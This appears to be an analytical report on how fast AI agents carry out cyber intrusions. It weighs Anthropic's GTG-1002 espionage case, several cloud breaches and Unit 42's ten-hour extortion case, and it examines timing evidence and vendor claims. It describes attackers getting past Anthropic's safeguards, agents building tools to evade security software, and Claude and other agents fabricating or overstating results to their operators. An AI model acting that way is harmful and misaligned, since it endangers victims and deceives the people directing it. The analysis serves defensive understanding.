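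A working week of this kind covers 45 of the 168 hours, including lunch breaks. If an operator starts a database extraction at a random moment in the nine-hour day, the chance that it finishes after the operator has gone home is roughly one in five for a two-hour extraction and two in three for a six-hour one. When that happens, the agent waits until nine the next morning. If it finishes at half past six on a Friday, it waits more than 62 hours, about ten times as long as the slowest extraction takes.

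Operators can avoid some of this waiting by starting short jobs in the morning and leaving long ones to run overnight, but it isn't certain that GTG-1002 did so. The office-hours pattern may describe only when people typed, in which case the agents could have continued through the night. If it describes all activity on the accounts, the agents were also mostly idle outside working hours, and a model twice as fast would have saved little time on any step that ran into the evening. Anthropic has not published the waiting times, so the elapsed time of even one complete intrusion remains unknown.

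### False findings and the checking they required

Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, reporting credentials that did not work and presenting publicly available information as an important discovery. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that in some attempts Claude reported gaining access to an internal system when it had not. He said this exaggeration made human review necessary.

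A false report takes time to deal with because someone has to discover that it is false, and the agent may then have to repeat hours of work or try a different approach. Some mistakes are easy to catch, such as a password that doesn't work. Judging whether a stolen document is secret takes more effort, because the reviewer has to know what is already public. Missing a mistake is worse. If an operator believed that an agent had a foothold and approved the next step, the agent could spend hours working from access that didn't exist.

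Anthropic says that the operators had to validate every claimed result carefully, which is hard to reconcile with its report that some reviews took as little as two minutes. That is enough time to read and approve a summary, but hardly enough to test a working attack or check a list of credentials. The operators may have checked results separately, as part of their 10 to 20% of the effort. They may also have approved some reports on trust, which could have caused a few of the campaign's many failures.

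The approval points probably had purposes besides catching errors. Breaking into a foreign ministry carries political risks, and a clumsy attempt can alert the target, so an intelligence service might want a person to decide whether to proceed even if its agents never made mistakes. A criminal attacking a random company has less reason to wait for approval. Anthropic treats false findings as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. More reliable models would reduce that obstacle, but a spy agency would still have other reasons to keep control.

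### The dispute over Anthropic's report

Security researchers objected to the report almost as soon as it appeared, mainly because it contained no indicators of compromise. Other organisations can use these traces, such as network addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, to check whether the same intruder has entered their systems. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security specialist known as djnn, who pointed out that providing such traces is normally the main purpose of a threat report and that outsiders could verify little of what Anthropic had written. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) adds that Anthropic did not answer the publication's requests for technical details.

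Klein replied that Anthropic had given the indicators to technology companies, research laboratories and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but did not want to publish them. Graham confirmed under oath that the company had taken steps to share them with partners, including other leading AI developers. This sharing counters the charge that Anthropic left every defender without information, but it does not help companies outside those agreements or researchers who want to check Anthropic's account.

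The Stack contrasts Anthropic's report with one that Volexity, a security firm, had published a month earlier about another group with suspected links to China. Volexity's report, unlike Anthropic's, included indicators of compromise. But Volexity could see only the attacks, not the attackers' accounts, so it had to infer the use of language models from signs such as nonsensical decisions and the pace of the campaign. Anthropic could see what the attackers it investigated asked Claude to do, but it relied on Claude's session records and contact with the victims to learn what had happened inside their networks. A strong public account would need evidence from both the attackers' accounts and the attacks themselves.

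Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but asked for more detail. She wrote on LinkedIn that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done as well. This is the most important objection about speed. Attackers have long automated network scanning, for example, so some of the one to four hours in Anthropic's first example would have been spent on automated work even in an intrusion run by people. Graham later clarified in testimony what the 80 to 90% figure meant, but he didn't separate Claude's contribution from that of the tools it used.

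Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate freely available models out of existence. Meta competed with Anthropic and released such models, so LeCun had an interest too. Anthropic does have commercial and political interests in the story. A warning that one operator with Claude can replace ten people also advertises Claude, and Graham used his testimony to argue for government testing of models and limits on exporting advanced chips to China.

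On the other hand, much of the account is unflattering to Anthropic. The company disclosed that attackers got past its safeguards, that it took up to two weeks to notice, and that its model invented results. It also corrected the reported request rate downwards within a day. A company that only wanted to impress people would probably have left out at least the invented results. None of this verifies the 80 to 90% figure, which is Anthropic's estimate from its own records.

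Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) also criticises the low success rate, asking what use the automation was if most attacks failed, and whether people working in a more traditional way would have broken into more organisations. The answer depends on how much effort each attempt took and which targets the group wanted. If one operator can start 30 intrusions and review them in a few hours, four successes may be an excellent result. But if the group badly wanted access to one particular ministry and its agents failed there, the other successes would matter little. Since Anthropic hasn't named the targets, outsiders can't tell which description fits better. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* likewise considers the operation's impact unknown, though it regards the use of AI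 as a notable development.

Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted the degree of autonomy. He asked Ars Technica why models would obey attackers 90% of the time when other users had to put up with flattery and refusals. The objection was reasonable in November 2025, but it looks much weaker now. Gambit's logs of the Mexican campaign later recorded Claude Code executing more than 5,000 commands in real intrusions, although with much closer direction. GTG-1002 had also put a great deal of skilled work into its framework before the attacks began, unlike most ordinary users of a coding agent.

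Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said that the attackers had invented nothing new and that defenders could already detect their tools. Anthropic agrees that the group relied on common tools and known techniques. The campaign is therefore limited evidence of how sophisticated AI attacks are, but the same methods can still become cheaper or faster to use.

The identity of the attackers was also in dispute. The Record noted that Anthropic had not explained why it linked the group to Beijing. China's foreign ministry complained of accusations without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. Graham later cited the group's network infrastructure, choice of targets and working hours as evidence. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use a closely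 monitored American model when they could build their own, and suggested they may have wanted Anthropic to notice. If so, the campaign would be a poor guide to how such a group works when it is trying to stay hidden.

The security company Palo Alto Networks, the AI Incident Database and MITRE evidently found Anthropic's account of the campaign credible, but none of them confirmed it with evidence of their own. Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* (2025) calls the campaign a watershed and refers to an analysis of artifacts, meaning traces left by the attackers, but that analysis was Anthropic's, and the paper presents no traces that the company collected itself. It also cites the campaign's entry in the AI Incident Database, an entry that gathers press coverage of Anthropic's announcement. MITRE's catalogue entry takes its list of techniques from Anthropic's report too.

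Palo Alto Networks, which sells automated defences, used the campaign to argue that security teams should give agents 90% of their work on detecting and investigating attacks. It described the attack as too fast for humans to react to. Anthropic's examples don't support that, because a break-in that takes one to four hours and pauses for approval leaves an alert defender time to respond. Palo Alto Networks was more careful about the operators' role. It described a thin layer of human control, with a person checking that each phase was sufficiently complete before the next began, and expected the need for that control to fade.

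Anthropic has since changed how it reports misuse. Its September 2026 threat report included indicators of compromise, and Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, found that security experts largely applauded the report. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, warned that companies would stop disclosing such cases if no one rewarded or required disclosure. Indicators such as network addresses can help victims recognise an intruder, but they would not be enough to establish how fast GTG-1002 worked. Only dated records of the agents' actions and the operators' replies could show how much of an intrusion was spent working rather than waiting.

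## Four cloud intrusions that took from eight minutes to 72 hours

An organisation with a cloud account rents computers, storage and software from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). The provider can log each request with its time and the identity behind it, which makes it easier to get dated records of an attacker's actions. In four cases published in 2026, investigators timed a cloud intrusion that showed signs of AI use. The times range from eight minutes to 72 hours, and each covers a different part of an attack.

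Cloud accounts suit agents because customers can do almost everything in them through documented programming interfaces. Listing users, reading a database and renting a machine are all short text requests, and the replies are text in a regular format, so an agent doesn't have to find its way around unfamiliar screens. Error messages often name the permission the agent lacks. The documentation is public, so models have very likely learned it in training. One stolen key can also open many services. In the first case below, the attacker used a single user's permissions to look through stored passwords, files, databases, logs and at least six other services. All of this helps ordinary scripts just as much, so speed alone is weak evidence that an agent was involved.

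### Eight minutes to administrator rights

On 28 November 2025, an attacker found a working key to an organisation's AWS account in storage the organisation had left public. Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, used AWS's logs to reconstruct what happened next. Both work for Sysdig, an American company that sells cloud security software.

The key belonged to a user that the organisation had probably created to automate AI tasks. The key gave broad read access but not administrator rights. Six minutes in, after some reconnaissance, the attacker was trying other identities in the account. The attacker escalated privileges at the eight-minute mark. The first attempt targeted a user whose name suggested administrator rights but who had none, and a later one gave the attacker a real administrator's key.

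The eight-minute figure may be slightly too low. Brucato and Clark write that eight minutes covered everything from the theft of the key to the successful escalation, but their timeline lists all the escalation attempts under one entry at 0:08 and gives no separate time for the one that worked. The attacker certainly had administrator rights by 0:11, when they created a new administrator user. The figure also excludes the attacker's earlier search for public storage with names typical of AI tools, which took an unknown amount of time.

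The intrusion went on for another hour and 40 minutes. The timeline lists nothing between 0:11 and 0:58, perhaps because the attacker was away or because the investigators left out minor requests. After that, the attacker ran AI models 13 times at the victim's expense, took over more users and searched a long list of services. At 1:42 they rented a powerful machine for AI work at almost $33 an hour, then shut it down five minutes later for no clear reason. Along the way, they collected passwords, logs, program code and internal files. They had used 19 identities by the time they lost access at 1:51. Brucato and Clark could not tell whether the attacker wanted to train a model or resell the computing power.

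The attacker's code suggested the use of AI because it had explanatory comments, handled errors thoroughly and appeared within minutes. The attacker also tried to enter accounts outside the organisation, including two whose numbers were digits in ascending and descending order. A later script tried to download material from a supposed Anthropic code repository that does not exist. Language models invent such details, but people can leave some of the same traces. Amazon's documentation uses the ascending number as a placeholder, so someone adapting a sample script might have forgotten to replace it. The nonexistent repository is harder to explain unless a model wrote the script.

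These traces are good evidence that a model wrote code for the attack, but much weaker evidence that a model chose the steps. Brucato and Clark call the intrusion "AI-assisted", but they also suggest that the attacker used models to make decisions in real time. In May 2026, Sysdig described a different intrusion as the first agent-driven one it had captured, so it evidently does not count the November case as an agent's work.

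An ordinary script could have been as fast as the eight-minute intrusion. The route to administrator rights was already publicly known, and a script prepared for it could have tried many users in seconds. Someone would have had to write that script beforehand or adapt it to this account during the intrusion, and a model probably saved time on that work. The organisation's mistakes may have saved the attacker more time, since it had published a working key and given a routine program far more rights than it needed.

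### From an exposed notebook to a database

The intrusion that Sysdig does attribute to an agent took place on 10 May 2026. The attacker entered through a notebook, a web page in which programmers write and run code. Its owner had left it reachable from the internet and had not fixed a known flaw. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) gives times to the second, which divide the attack as follows.

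| Stage | Starts (UTC) | Lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Foothold in the notebook and theft of credentials | 18:23:44 | About 15 minutes |
| No recorded activity | About 18:38 | 48 minutes |
| Search of the cloud account for further credentials | 19:26:31 | 4 minutes |
| Survey of an internal server and copying of a database | 19:30:30 | 113 seconds |

Clark says the whole chain took under an hour, but his timestamps add up to almost 69 minutes. He also mentions a four-minute gap between the theft of the credentials and their first use in the cloud account, and suggests that the attacker was moving them from one set of tools to another. But his timestamps show about 62 minutes between the start of the theft and that first use. His explanation might still fit the 48-minute pause. If the agent was waiting for a person to transfer the credentials, the wait took up 70% of the elapsed time.

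The pause also gives this intrusion a breakout time, the industry's main measure of speed, of more than an hour, whether the cloud account or the internal server counts as the second system. Criminals averaged 29 minutes in 2025, when agents were rare. The intrusion was therefore slower than average by this measure, even though the agent went through a server and its database in under two minutes.

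Copying the database took only part of the two minutes. The agent spent the first 83 seconds surveying the server, where it found the database's password. It then sent three database commands within 30 seconds. According to Clark, the attacker got the full contents, though the last command specified six tables by name.

Clark is much surer about the use of AI than he and Brucato were about the November case. He accepts that a good script can also work fast and run several sessions in parallel. For him the question is whether someone had written the steps before the session started or whether software composed them as it went along. He gives four signs of the latter:

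- Commands used what earlier commands had just found. The database password came from a file that the agent had read moments before, and in the cloud account it picked out a stored key about 20 seconds after requesting the list.
- The commands printed a row of dashes between one result and the next and often limited the length of the output, which is convenient for a program that has to read the answer and unnecessary for a person.
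- A comment in Chinese, meaning "See what else we can do", appeared among the commands.
- The agent copied tables from a database that nothing on the server identified, apparently guessing what kind of application it belonged to.

The first sign is the most persuasive, because a fixed list of steps cannot contain a password that nobody has found yet. The guess is less convincing. The agent requested a list of the database's tables eight seconds before it copied the first one, which is long enough for a model to read the list and not need to guess. A script with preset table names would also look like guesswork. A person could have typed the comment. Clark rules this out because the commands came from six network addresses at what he calls a sub-second pace, but he also counts one block of commands every ten seconds. Ten seconds is a plausible time for a model to read a result and write the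 next command, and it would be quick for a person.

He concedes that a well-made script might show any one of the formatting habits, and that conventional software could reuse its own findings if someone wrote enough code to interpret them. His argument depends on all the signs appearing together in 113 seconds. The argument is convincing for the last stage and fairly convincing for the cloud stage, where the agent also acted on what it had just read. The signs don't appear in the notebook part, so a person may have run it.

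Clark does not say who owned the systems. Security companies often set up decoys to record attackers, and a decoy would probably be easier to get through than a company's real network.

A script written for this target could have copied the database in seconds, but the attacker could hardly have prepared one, because the attacker found the password and table names only during the intrusion. Clark, who says "We are watching attackers replace their scripts with AI," therefore describes the change as one in what attackers spend on each new kind of target, which is the model's running time instead of programming time.

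### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

On 8 September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that an attacker who was probably after money had broken into an organisation's cloud systems in the second quarter of 2026 and used them to steal other organisations' credentials. After compromising the cloud systems, the attacker planned, built and ran this operation in less than six hours, a figure that includes programming time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reported that the attacker stole thousands of third-party credentials.

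The attacker built an orchestration framework from an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of instructions for agents, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. The framework's agents scanned for targets and collected what they found. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) adds that the framework fixed its own faults without an operator.

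The six-hour figure excludes the time the attacker needed to break into the first organisation. Google's investigators at Mandiant may know how long that took, but the coverage doesn't report it. The figure may also exclude some of the planning. ITPro and SiliconANGLE both describe the instruction files as preconfigured, and if the attacker wrote them for an earlier operation, that work happened before the six hours began.

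This is also the least targeted of the four cases, since the agents took whatever credentials they could find. Even 2,000 credentials in six hours would be one every 11 seconds, but that rate covers many victims and doesn't show how long any one intrusion took. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, cited the case when he warned that criminals will favour attacks "faster than we can respond to". His warning seems fair for the third parties, each of which may have had only brief contact with the agents, but the organisation whose cloud systems hosted the operation had up to six hours to notice it.

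The evidence of AI use in the six-hour case appears to be more direct than Sysdig's. The coverage describes the prompt and the instruction files, which suggests that Mandiant recovered the attacker's working material and did not have to infer the use of a model from the style of the commands. Google expressed no doubt that agents did the work, but it was cautious about how independently they acted. In September it said it had not seen attackers use fully autonomous attack pipelines against real targets. The six-hour case fits that statement, since a person chose the purpose and supplied the prompt.

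The statement may not have stayed true for long. The 16 November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, describes attackers increasingly moving to autonomous multi-agent frameworks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) had covered this kind of software in October.

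The agents probably saved time in building the system and repairing it when something failed, since an ordinary finished script could have scanned and harvested at least as fast. ITPro reports that groups working at this speed and scale are usually larger and have more resources. That is plausible, but no one has published how many hours such a group would need.

### Seventy-two hours against "weeks"

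Only one of the four cases can be compared with how long a human-run attack would have taken. In July 2026 the Israeli security company Sygnia described a lone attacker who took about 72 hours to attack a global organisation with a large AWS environment. Sygnia said the attack would otherwise have taken weeks.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*, the attacker first obtained a key through weaknesses in an internet-facing application. The attacker then simultaneously searched for more credentials, set up ways to get back in, copied databases, and disrupted services to show the victim what else they could do. Elektrine's *Sygnia*, a summary posted on social media, describes the 72 hours as running from first access to broad compromise of the cloud environment. Broad compromise, unlike the creation of an administrator, has no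 exact moment, so a different investigator might have placed the end a day earlier or later.

Accounts also differ on whether the extortion succeeded. OODA Loop's *Lone Attacker Uses AI to Breach AWS Cloud Environment in 72 Hours* says that the attacker extorted the victim, while ThaiCERT's *Lone Hacker Uses AI to Successfully Breach AWS Cloud Environment* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, mentions only an attempt. Any negotiation over payment would have added to the 72 hours.

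The comparison with "weeks" is an estimate, which ThaiCERT gives as several weeks for one person. Suppose the work would take that person three weeks. By the calendar, 72 hours is seven times as fast. But three weeks of eight-hour weekdays is 120 hours of work, so an operation that ran day and night for 72 hours would work only 1.7 times as fast. The rest of the gain would come from running without breaks. Four people who split the 120 hours evenly could finish in four working days without any agent.

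According to Elektrine, Sygnia saw signs of AI in the attacker's scripts, neatly structured report files and highly parallel activity. One person could hardly search for credentials, copy databases and disrupt services at once by hand, but a small group could. The parallel activity is therefore good evidence of automation if Sygnia had independent grounds for thinking the attacker was alone. If it inferred a lone attacker partly from the signs of AI, the argument is circular, and the comparison with the weeks one person would need loses its basis too.

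Sygnia doesn't make clear how much the AI did. It refers to "AI-assisted or agentic workflows", which could mean an agent running commands in the victim's account or a person pasting a chatbot's scripts into a terminal. OODA Loop quotes Sygnia as saying that AI accelerated reconnaissance, tool development, command structuring and adaptation to the victim's environment, all of which a chatbot could help with.

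Three days is also plenty of time for an attacker using ordinary scripts, particularly against this victim, which Infosecurity Magazine reports had gaps in its monitoring, identity controls and incident preparation. Avi Dayan, who heads incident response at Sygnia, said the main lesson for his team was how fast the attacker moved after entry and how much they did in a short time. The amount done may be better evidence of AI use than the speed. A prepared script can be very quick at one task, but fitting scripts to databases, build systems and running applications in the same three days would be a lot of work for one person.

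### Why the four times are not comparable

| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Measured by | Human-run time for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key, November 2025 | Attacker takes the key from public storage | Attacker gains administrator rights | About 8 minutes, 11 at most | Brucato and Clark | None given |
| Exposed notebook, May 2026 | First connection to the notebook | Last command to the database | 69 minutes | Clark | None given |
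| Mass credential theft, second quarter of 2026 | After the attacker has compromised a first organisation | Attacker holds thousands of credentials | Under 6 hours | Google, via Infosecurity Magazine | None given |
| Extortion, reported July 2026 | First access | Broad compromise of the cloud environment | About 72 hours | Sygnia, via Elektrine | "Weeks" for one person, by estimate |

The eight-minute and 72-hour figures measure different things, so they don't show that the November attacker was faster than Sygnia's. The eight minutes cover only privilege escalation and a little reconnaissance before it, while the 72 hours cover the whole intrusion. Sygnia's attacker may have gained similar rights in the first ten minutes and spent the rest of the three days using them. The November intrusion lasted 111 minutes from first access to its end, and it might have gone on for days if the attacker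 had not lost access.

How well a victim protects its account can matter more than the attacker's tools. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes attackers who used language models to automate credential theft and went from a developer's own computer to full administration of a cloud platform in less than 72 hours. The November attacker gained roughly the same access in eight minutes, but had started with a key to the cloud account itself.

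Very short times can also come from long campaigns. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes an AI-run intrusion that lasted 16 days and spread over four accounts, during which the attacker's software sent 56 requests in 141 milliseconds. Reported separately, the 16 days and the 141 milliseconds would give opposite impressions of the attacker's speed.

### How investigators tell an agent from a script

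The 141-millisecond burst averaged one request every two and a half milliseconds, far too fast for a language model to read each reply and write the next request. Conventional code must have sent it, though an agent may have written or started that code. A pace of several seconds per step, like the ten seconds in the notebook case, fits a model better, provided that each step depends on the result of the one before. Pace is still a rough guide, because an agent can run a fast script and a programmer can build delays into one.

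Invented account numbers and well-commented code are evidence of who wrote a piece of text, but not of when. A criminal could have a chatbot write a script days before an attack, and the victim's logs would contain the same mistakes as if an agent had written it during the attack. To show that an agent was choosing the steps, investigators need either commands that would make no sense without an earlier result, as in the notebook case, or the attacker's instructions to the agent, as Google apparently had.

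Whether a person or an agent is running an intrusion may also change from one stage to the next. *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu's November 2026 analysis for the security company Bitdefender, separates the parts of a ransomware attack in which a person was at the keyboard from the parts that an agent ran in a loop. The attack was the first such hybrid that Bitdefender had investigated. The notebook case may well have been another. If so, a single label such as "agent-driven" would attribute the person's delays to the agent.

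Investigators can see AI where there was none, or miss it. Sysdig, Google and Sygnia sell security products or services and can profit from a new kind of threat, so they have some reason to read ambiguous traces as AI. On the other hand, several of the traces are mistakes, which Brucato and Clark expect to become rarer as agents improve. A competent agent might pass for a skilled person or a good script, and the published cases would then over-represent clumsy agents.

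Records from the company that runs the model could settle many of these doubts, as Anthropic's did for the espionage campaign of September 2025, but they exist only if the attacker uses a commercial service. SiliconANGLE reports that a group with alleged links to China is suspected of running freely available models inside cloud systems it had broken into, where no model provider could see its prompts.

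Measuring from first access also makes it hard to compare agents with scripts. Someone who uses a script does much of the work before first access, where the victim's logs don't record it, while an agent does the equivalent work inside the victim's systems. An attacker who spends two days writing a script and eight minutes running it will appear faster than one whose agent takes 69 minutes with no preparation, even though the second attacker would have the database almost two days sooner if both started at the same time.

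## An extortion intrusion completed in under ten hours

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attacker who used AI agents to work through a company's network in less than ten hours and then negotiated over a ransom. Unit 42 estimates that people would normally have needed around two weeks, a more definite comparison than the unspecified number of "weeks" Sygnia gave for the 72-hour cloud attack. The attacker used more than 50 techniques from MITRE's public catalogue and didn't need a previously unknown software flaw.

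Many news outlets called this a ransomware attack because the original version of Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* did. Unit 42 corrected the word the next day. Cornelißen (2026) compares the two versions in *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day*, a German analysis, and points out that Unit 42 reports negotiations with an extortionist but no encryption. Without encryption, investigators have no obvious point at which to stop timing the intrusion.

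### From a web service to the company's own AI

The attacker got in through a web service open to the internet. One agent then mapped the company's internal services, and others searched its source code for passwords and access tokens that programmers had left there. The attacker used the tokens to get into the system that stored the company's most important credentials, and obtained administrator rights from it.

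The attacker next targeted the software that automatically tests and releases the company's programs, took keys to the company's cloud accounts from it, and used them to run the company's own AI services. As a result, the company paid for some of the computing behind the attack, and the attacker's requests were harder to distinguish from employees' ordinary use of AI. The agents also set up ways to get back in through five different parts of the company's systems.

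The attacker tried to hide a backdoor in the company's infrastructure code, the files from which software builds its cloud systems, but the company's review rules blocked the change. Cornelißen notes that this is the only defence in the account that demonstrably held, and that any team could switch on such a rule in an afternoon. An agent can write a change in seconds, but under such a rule it has to wait for someone at the victim company to approve it.

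The attacker also had an agent write an 80-page technical audit of the company's security, which listed dozens of the exploited weaknesses, and left it for the victim. Unit 42 doesn't explain the audit's purpose or publish any of its text. The audit may have been meant to pressure the company. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a ransomware case in which the attacker produced a detailed analysis of the stolen data and the victim's legal risks during negotiations. Sophos strongly suspects that a model wrote the analysis.

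Much of this work suits a language model. People find it tedious to search a large codebase for forgotten passwords and work out which system each one opens. Unit 42 says the agents were designed to read the raw output of their tools and quickly take the next step, which cut the time between steps. Sakshi Grover, an analyst at the research firm IDC, said that each of the company's platforms may have had its own controls, but the connections between them created the path, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026). The agents could find and try each connection with little delay.

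### What the attacker decided

Unit 42 writes that the attacker used AI to breach the network "autonomously", but in the caption to its diagram of the attack, it says the attacker set the objectives and made the consequential decisions. As Cornelißen describes the diagram, the person also judged which paths were working, returned to tasks where agents had got stuck, and kept the shared record that all the agents used. The person appears to have handled the negotiations too, since Unit 42 reports what "the threat actor" said in them.

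Five kinds of agent worked under the person. They mapped what the company exposed to the internet, developed ways to break in, sorted stolen credentials, tested access to several types of system in parallel, and wrote up the results. When an attempt failed, the agents used the failure to plan the next one without waiting for instructions.

Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research called it a human-directed intrusion in which AI handled delegated tactical work, a description that fits the diagram better than "autonomously" does. Unit 42's leaders were also cautious in a press briefing. In CyberScoop's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, Sherrod DeGrippo, its vice president of threat intelligence, says that fully agentic attacks are not far off, "but right now it's piece by piece by piece". Unit 42 has since tracked further campaigns run with autonomous agents, which Dekel and Fakterman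 (2026) survey in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*.

The evidence that agents did the work comes from two sources. One is the attacker, who told Unit 42 during the negotiations that the attack used frontier models and agent frameworks built for attacking. Cornelißen is right to be suspicious of this claim, since Unit 42 never marks it as verified and an extortionist has a reason to sound formidable. Unit 42 names no model or framework, and it did not answer when The Register asked.

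The other source is the traces that Unit 42 found:

- Requests went to several frontier AI agents in parallel.
- Structured text files passed information between agents and from one session to the next.
- Custom scripts managed the operation, and details of their interface gave Unit 42 high confidence that a model had written them.

The scripts are the weakest evidence, since a person may have run them. The parallel requests and the files are much better evidence of an orchestration framework. GTG-1002's agents kept similar notes so they could resume work after an interruption. Together with the attacker's statement, the traces are good evidence that agents carried out much of the intrusion. They are weaker evidence of how often the person stepped in, and Unit 42 gives no figure for operator time.

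### Ten hours against two weeks

Unit 42 doesn't say exactly when the ten hours start or end. They probably run from the break-in at the web service to the use of the company's AI services, the first and last events in its "10-hour operational timeline". The negotiations almost certainly came afterwards. It is unclear whether the ten hours include the agents' search for a way in from outside. Unit 42 gives no times for individual stages, so nobody can calculate a breakout time.

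Still, the ten-hour figure covers more of an intrusion than most others published so far. Anthropic timed two steps of GTG-1002's work and left out any hours its agents spent waiting for a reviewer. Unit 42's ten hours include any waiting between the endpoints, so if a person had to make the important decisions, they did so without an overnight break.

The two-week figure is an estimate. Unit 42 compares the impact to a co-ordinated effort by several red teams, which are security specialists a company hires to test its systems by attacking them. Unit 42 did not time red teams on the same network, and it doesn't explain how it arrived at the figure. At the press briefing, Sam Rubin, who leads Unit 42, estimated "at least 10 days" for what appears to be the same case, which his team was still investigating. According to CyberScoop's report of the briefing, the attacker exploited 50 applications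 and other weaknesses, but Unit 42 counts 50 techniques in its published account, so the details were perhaps still unsettled.

How much faster the agents were depends on what a "week" means.

| Human-run time | Hours | Speed-up if the agents took ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks of eight-hour weekdays (Unit 42's estimate) | 80 | 8 times |
| Ten days by the clock (Rubin's estimate) | 240 | 24 times |
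| Two weeks by the clock (Unit 42's estimate) | 336 | About 34 times |

Because the intrusion took less than ten hours, each factor is a minimum if the estimate behind it is right. Rubin may have meant working days, in which case his ten days and Unit 42's two weeks both equal 80 working hours.

The factor of 8 is the better measure of how much faster the work itself went, because the factor of 34 also counts the nights and weekends when a red team isn't working. Those hours matter to the victim, who has two weeks to notice the red team but less than half a day to notice the agents. But criminals don't have to keep a red team's hours. A crew working in shifts around the clock could do 80 hours of work in three days and eight hours, which would reduce the agents' advantage from 34 times to 8 without anyone working faster.

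The attacker needed the tokens to get administrator rights, and those rights to get the cloud keys, so eight people could not simply have split the 80 hours and finished in ten. In a chain like this, a human team spends much of the elapsed time reading results and deciding what to try next. This suggests that agents shortened the intrusion as well as saving labour.

They probably saved a lot of labour as well. Suppose "several red teams" means three teams of three people. Two working weeks for nine people is 720 hours of work, while the attacker spent at most ten hours on the intrusion, not counting preparation. That would be a 72-fold saving in labour, compared with an eightfold saving in time. The team sizes are invented, but the labour saving would exceed the time saving for any group of more than one person.

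A harder problem is that the two-week figure covers more work than a human extortionist would have bothered to do. Someone who wants a ransom needs something to threaten the victim with, not 50 techniques, five kinds of hidden access or an 80-page audit. Red teams write long reports because their clients pay for them, but Unit 42 doesn't say whether its two weeks include the writing.

Palo Alto Networks' own figures for real attackers are much lower than two weeks. *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* reports that the average time from first access to exfiltration fell from nine days in 2021 to two days in 2024, and that it was under an hour in one case in five. Two days is only about five times as long as ten hours, and the fastest fifth of intruders finished stealing data in less than a tenth of the time the agents may have taken for the whole intrusion. Those intruders usually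 had a narrower job, though, and stealing data can be the end of an intrusion or an early step in it. The agents in the ten-hour case took the cloud keys at some point before the end, but Unit 42 doesn't say when.

Unit 42 has a commercial interest in reporting a large speedup, and it ends its account by recommending the company's product for defending against frontier AI. If Unit 42's estimate is roughly right, an eightfold speedup is plausible for a broad intrusion. The case gives little reason to think a criminal seeking a single database would see the same gain, since people were already doing that within hours, sometimes minutes.

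### Preparation that cut weeks to days

The ten hours also exclude any time the attacker spent preparing the agent framework. Sophos found an example of such preparation in May 2026, when it discovered an attacker's device connected to a customer's network. About a dozen AI agents, co-ordinated through a commercial coding assistant, were writing, testing and improving tools meant to evade security software. Sophos says the agents did weeks of manual work in days. The same attacker later used the tools to deploy ransomware and steal data.

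The "days" cover the development of the tools, from first versions to ones the operator considered usable, but Sophos doesn't publish the start or end date. Sophos could have measured this time, because the agents saved each result in a system that normally records when every change was made. The "weeks" are Sophos's estimate of how long a human developer would take, and, as with the red teams, nobody timed a person on the same task.

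Sophos's first account of the case, *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, gives no timings. It stresses that people drove the process, reviewed the results and decided what to try next, and it describes AI's part in developing the malware as fairly limited. The later report also describes human review, but its main argument is about speed. The two accounts are compatible, since agents can shorten the work between reviews. But some of the gain in speed may come from ordinary automation, which programmers have long used to run tests without a language model, and some from running a dozen agents in parallel.

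The agents' results are also doubtful. By the end, the agents were reporting almost universal success in their notes, but Sophos found that the evidence did not fully support this. GTG-1002's operators also had agents that overstated their achievements. If some of the tools did not work, the operator got less in those few days than a careful developer would have produced in weeks, so the true time saving was smaller.

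Neither breakout time nor dwell time would reflect this saving, because both are measured from first access. If an attacker reaches a second machine 30 minutes after entering the victim's network, the breakout time is 30 minutes whether preparing the tools took three weeks by hand or three days with agents.

Better preparation can still affect those measures indirectly. GTG-2002's agent had to stop and rewrite its tools when security software blocked it. An intruder whose tools work the first time avoids that delay, so breakout time may fall. Tools that are harder to detect may also lengthen dwell time. An investigator couldn't tell from the victim's logs that either change came from agents working weeks earlier. Sophos could describe this preparation only because the attacker left the whole project on a device it could examine, and it expects that AI use is more common than any security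 company can prove.

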